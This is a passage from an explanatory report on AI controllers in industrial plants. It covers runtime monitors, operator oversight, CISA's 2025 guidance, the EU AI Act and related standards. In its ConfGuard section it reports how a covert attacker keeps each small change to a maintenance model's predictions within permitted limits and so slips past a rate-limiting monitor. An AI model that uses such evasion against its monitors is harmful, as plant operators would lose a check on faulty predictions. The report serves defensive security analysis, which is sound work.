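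The guarantee holds only if such an action always exists. When the filter finds none, the drone receives a command to stop, which is cautious but may not be safe. An earlier paper, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), deals with attacks so extensive that the readings fit several different states. The more sensors an attacker may control, the more possible states the filter must allow for, and the less freedom the controller has.

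### Tests of monitors

*Dual Stress* (2026) tested a monitor on a navigation controller that plans its path by calculation, rather than on a learned controller. Braking when the monitor raised an alarm avoided 82 of 85 collisions (96.5%). The researchers had not yet compared this with braking equally hard at moments without an alarm, so the result shows that braking helped, but not how much the alarm's timing contributed.

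They also tested the monitor under 11 altered conditions without readjusting it. In most of them, one of its two warning signals accounted for 23% to 28% of the collisions that braking could have prevented. Under the two heaviest sensor corruptions, its share fell to 20% and 17%, while the other signal alone covered many more cases. Using two signals therefore made the monitor less dependent on either one. However, nobody had chosen these corruptions to deceive the monitor.

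In *ConfGuard*, the attacker tried to deceive the monitor. The attack lowered a model's prediction of how many operating cycles a machine had left, so that the maintenance agent would treat healthy machines as close to failure. A monitor that checked only whether the prediction was between 0 and 125 cycles caught none of these attacks. When the monitor also limited how far the prediction could move over time, the success rate of an attack that used one fixed pattern of changes fell from 100% to 14%.

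A covert attacker, who constantly recalculated the changes and kept each step within the permitted range, still succeeded on 64% of healthy cases. This figure is an upper limit because the attacker was given unrealistically precise control over the prediction. Attempts to hide a real failure succeeded in 22% of cases, with or without a monitor. The rate was lower because an attack could typically raise the prediction by only 9 cycles but lower it by 67.

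A success rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor is worth installing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability cost, meaning the performance lost because of the monitor. The 82 avoided collisions count as safety gained and the other three as remaining hazard, but these figures don't show how often the vehicle would brake unnecessarily.

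### What can an operator catch?

A person can also act as a monitor if there is enough time. With the tank at 260 centimetres and the inlet fully open, an operator has 25 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and start closing the valve. Many drones and robots can fail much faster. An operator has a much better chance with a slow drift over several hours, or when there are other ways to check what the model reports.

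An operator watching a screen sees the same false tank level that the monitoring system receives. CISA and its partners therefore advise plants to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. For example, an operator can walk to the tank and read a gauge on its side, which measures the level independently.

False alarms use up the attention this requires. At two minutes each, checking the 390 false alarms a day in the earlier example would take 13 hours, while checking eight would take 16 minutes. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human mistakes. It advises plants to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events.

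When an AI system usually works, staff may stop looking for things it misses and lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. CISA lists both risks but gives no measurements of either. Manual control is a poor fallback if nobody has practised it for a year, so a plant could schedule regular periods without the learned controller. The daily alternation in Luo and colleagues' test suggests this is practical for at least some processes.

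### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It places AI in a plant using the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels:

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
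| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictive maintenance and advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, and threat detection |

None of these examples is a reinforcement-learning controller that chooses valve positions itself, like the one at Yokkaichi. The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. If AI changes the control logic, they recommend having a person intervene at points set by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

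Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies ask plants to decide in advance the thresholds for switching back, and to write ways of bypassing or replacing the AI into their safety and incident plans. They also want buyers to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off under agreed conditions.

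The guidance recommends testing first on purpose-built equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in the working plant. It also recommends regular red teaming, in which testers attack the plant's own AI system to find its weaknesses, and lists adversarial inputs and data poisoning among the threats plants should plan for. It sets no perturbation budget or pass mark, so two plants could follow it and run tests of very different strength.

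One of its monitoring examples is a statistical check for outliers in a maintenance model's predictions. Such a check could miss the covert attacker in *ConfGuard*, because a series of small steps may contain no outlier.

In their guidance, all of which is voluntary, the agencies encourage plants to explore interpretable models and explanation tools, but say it is "an open question" whether these techniques would be adequate for OT. The blind tests of explanation methods give good reason for that doubt.

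### What the law requires

The closest binding rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, technical measures must address "adversarial examples", data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Backup or fail-safe plans may provide robustness under the article, and these would include a fallback controller.

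Article 15 doesn't define an appropriate level in numbers. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and aim to help standards writers connect the legal terms to machine-learning research. For instance, the paragraph on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after installation. A controller that no longer learns also affects its own future inputs, but only the article's general resilience duty covers it.

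These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private plant could therefore run an older controller for years without meeting Article 15.

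The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition leaves unclear whether a steam-saving controller with a reliable fallback counts, and a vendor might argue that such a controller endangers nobody and so falls outside the rules.

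Machines are regulated separately. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers software, cybersecurity and AI in machines, replaces the older directive from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Omnibus removed machines from the direct scope of Article 15 and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that standards on AI under the regulation were not yet available in August 2026. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* attributes the change to industry lobbying and argues that it leaves a gap in protection.

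Technical standards are also incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report on safety functions, the parts of a system that prevent dangerous failures. It covers the use of AI inside safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. Simplex is based on the second approach. ISO/IEC is preparing a more formal specification under the same title, and the comment period for its third part, on examples, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series will cover how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

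In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which classes adversarial inputs as "evasion" attacks. A shared vocabulary makes it easier for a buyer to specify which attacks a vendor must test against, but the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to run the tests.

| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | Binding? | Names adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
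| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Published December 2025 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, from those dates | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Yes, from those dates | Not directly; the AI requirements must reflect Article 15 |
| NIST taxonomy | Published 2025 | No | Yes |
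| ISO/IEC technical report | Published January 2024, with a successor in preparation | No | The successor's scope covers security threats in general |
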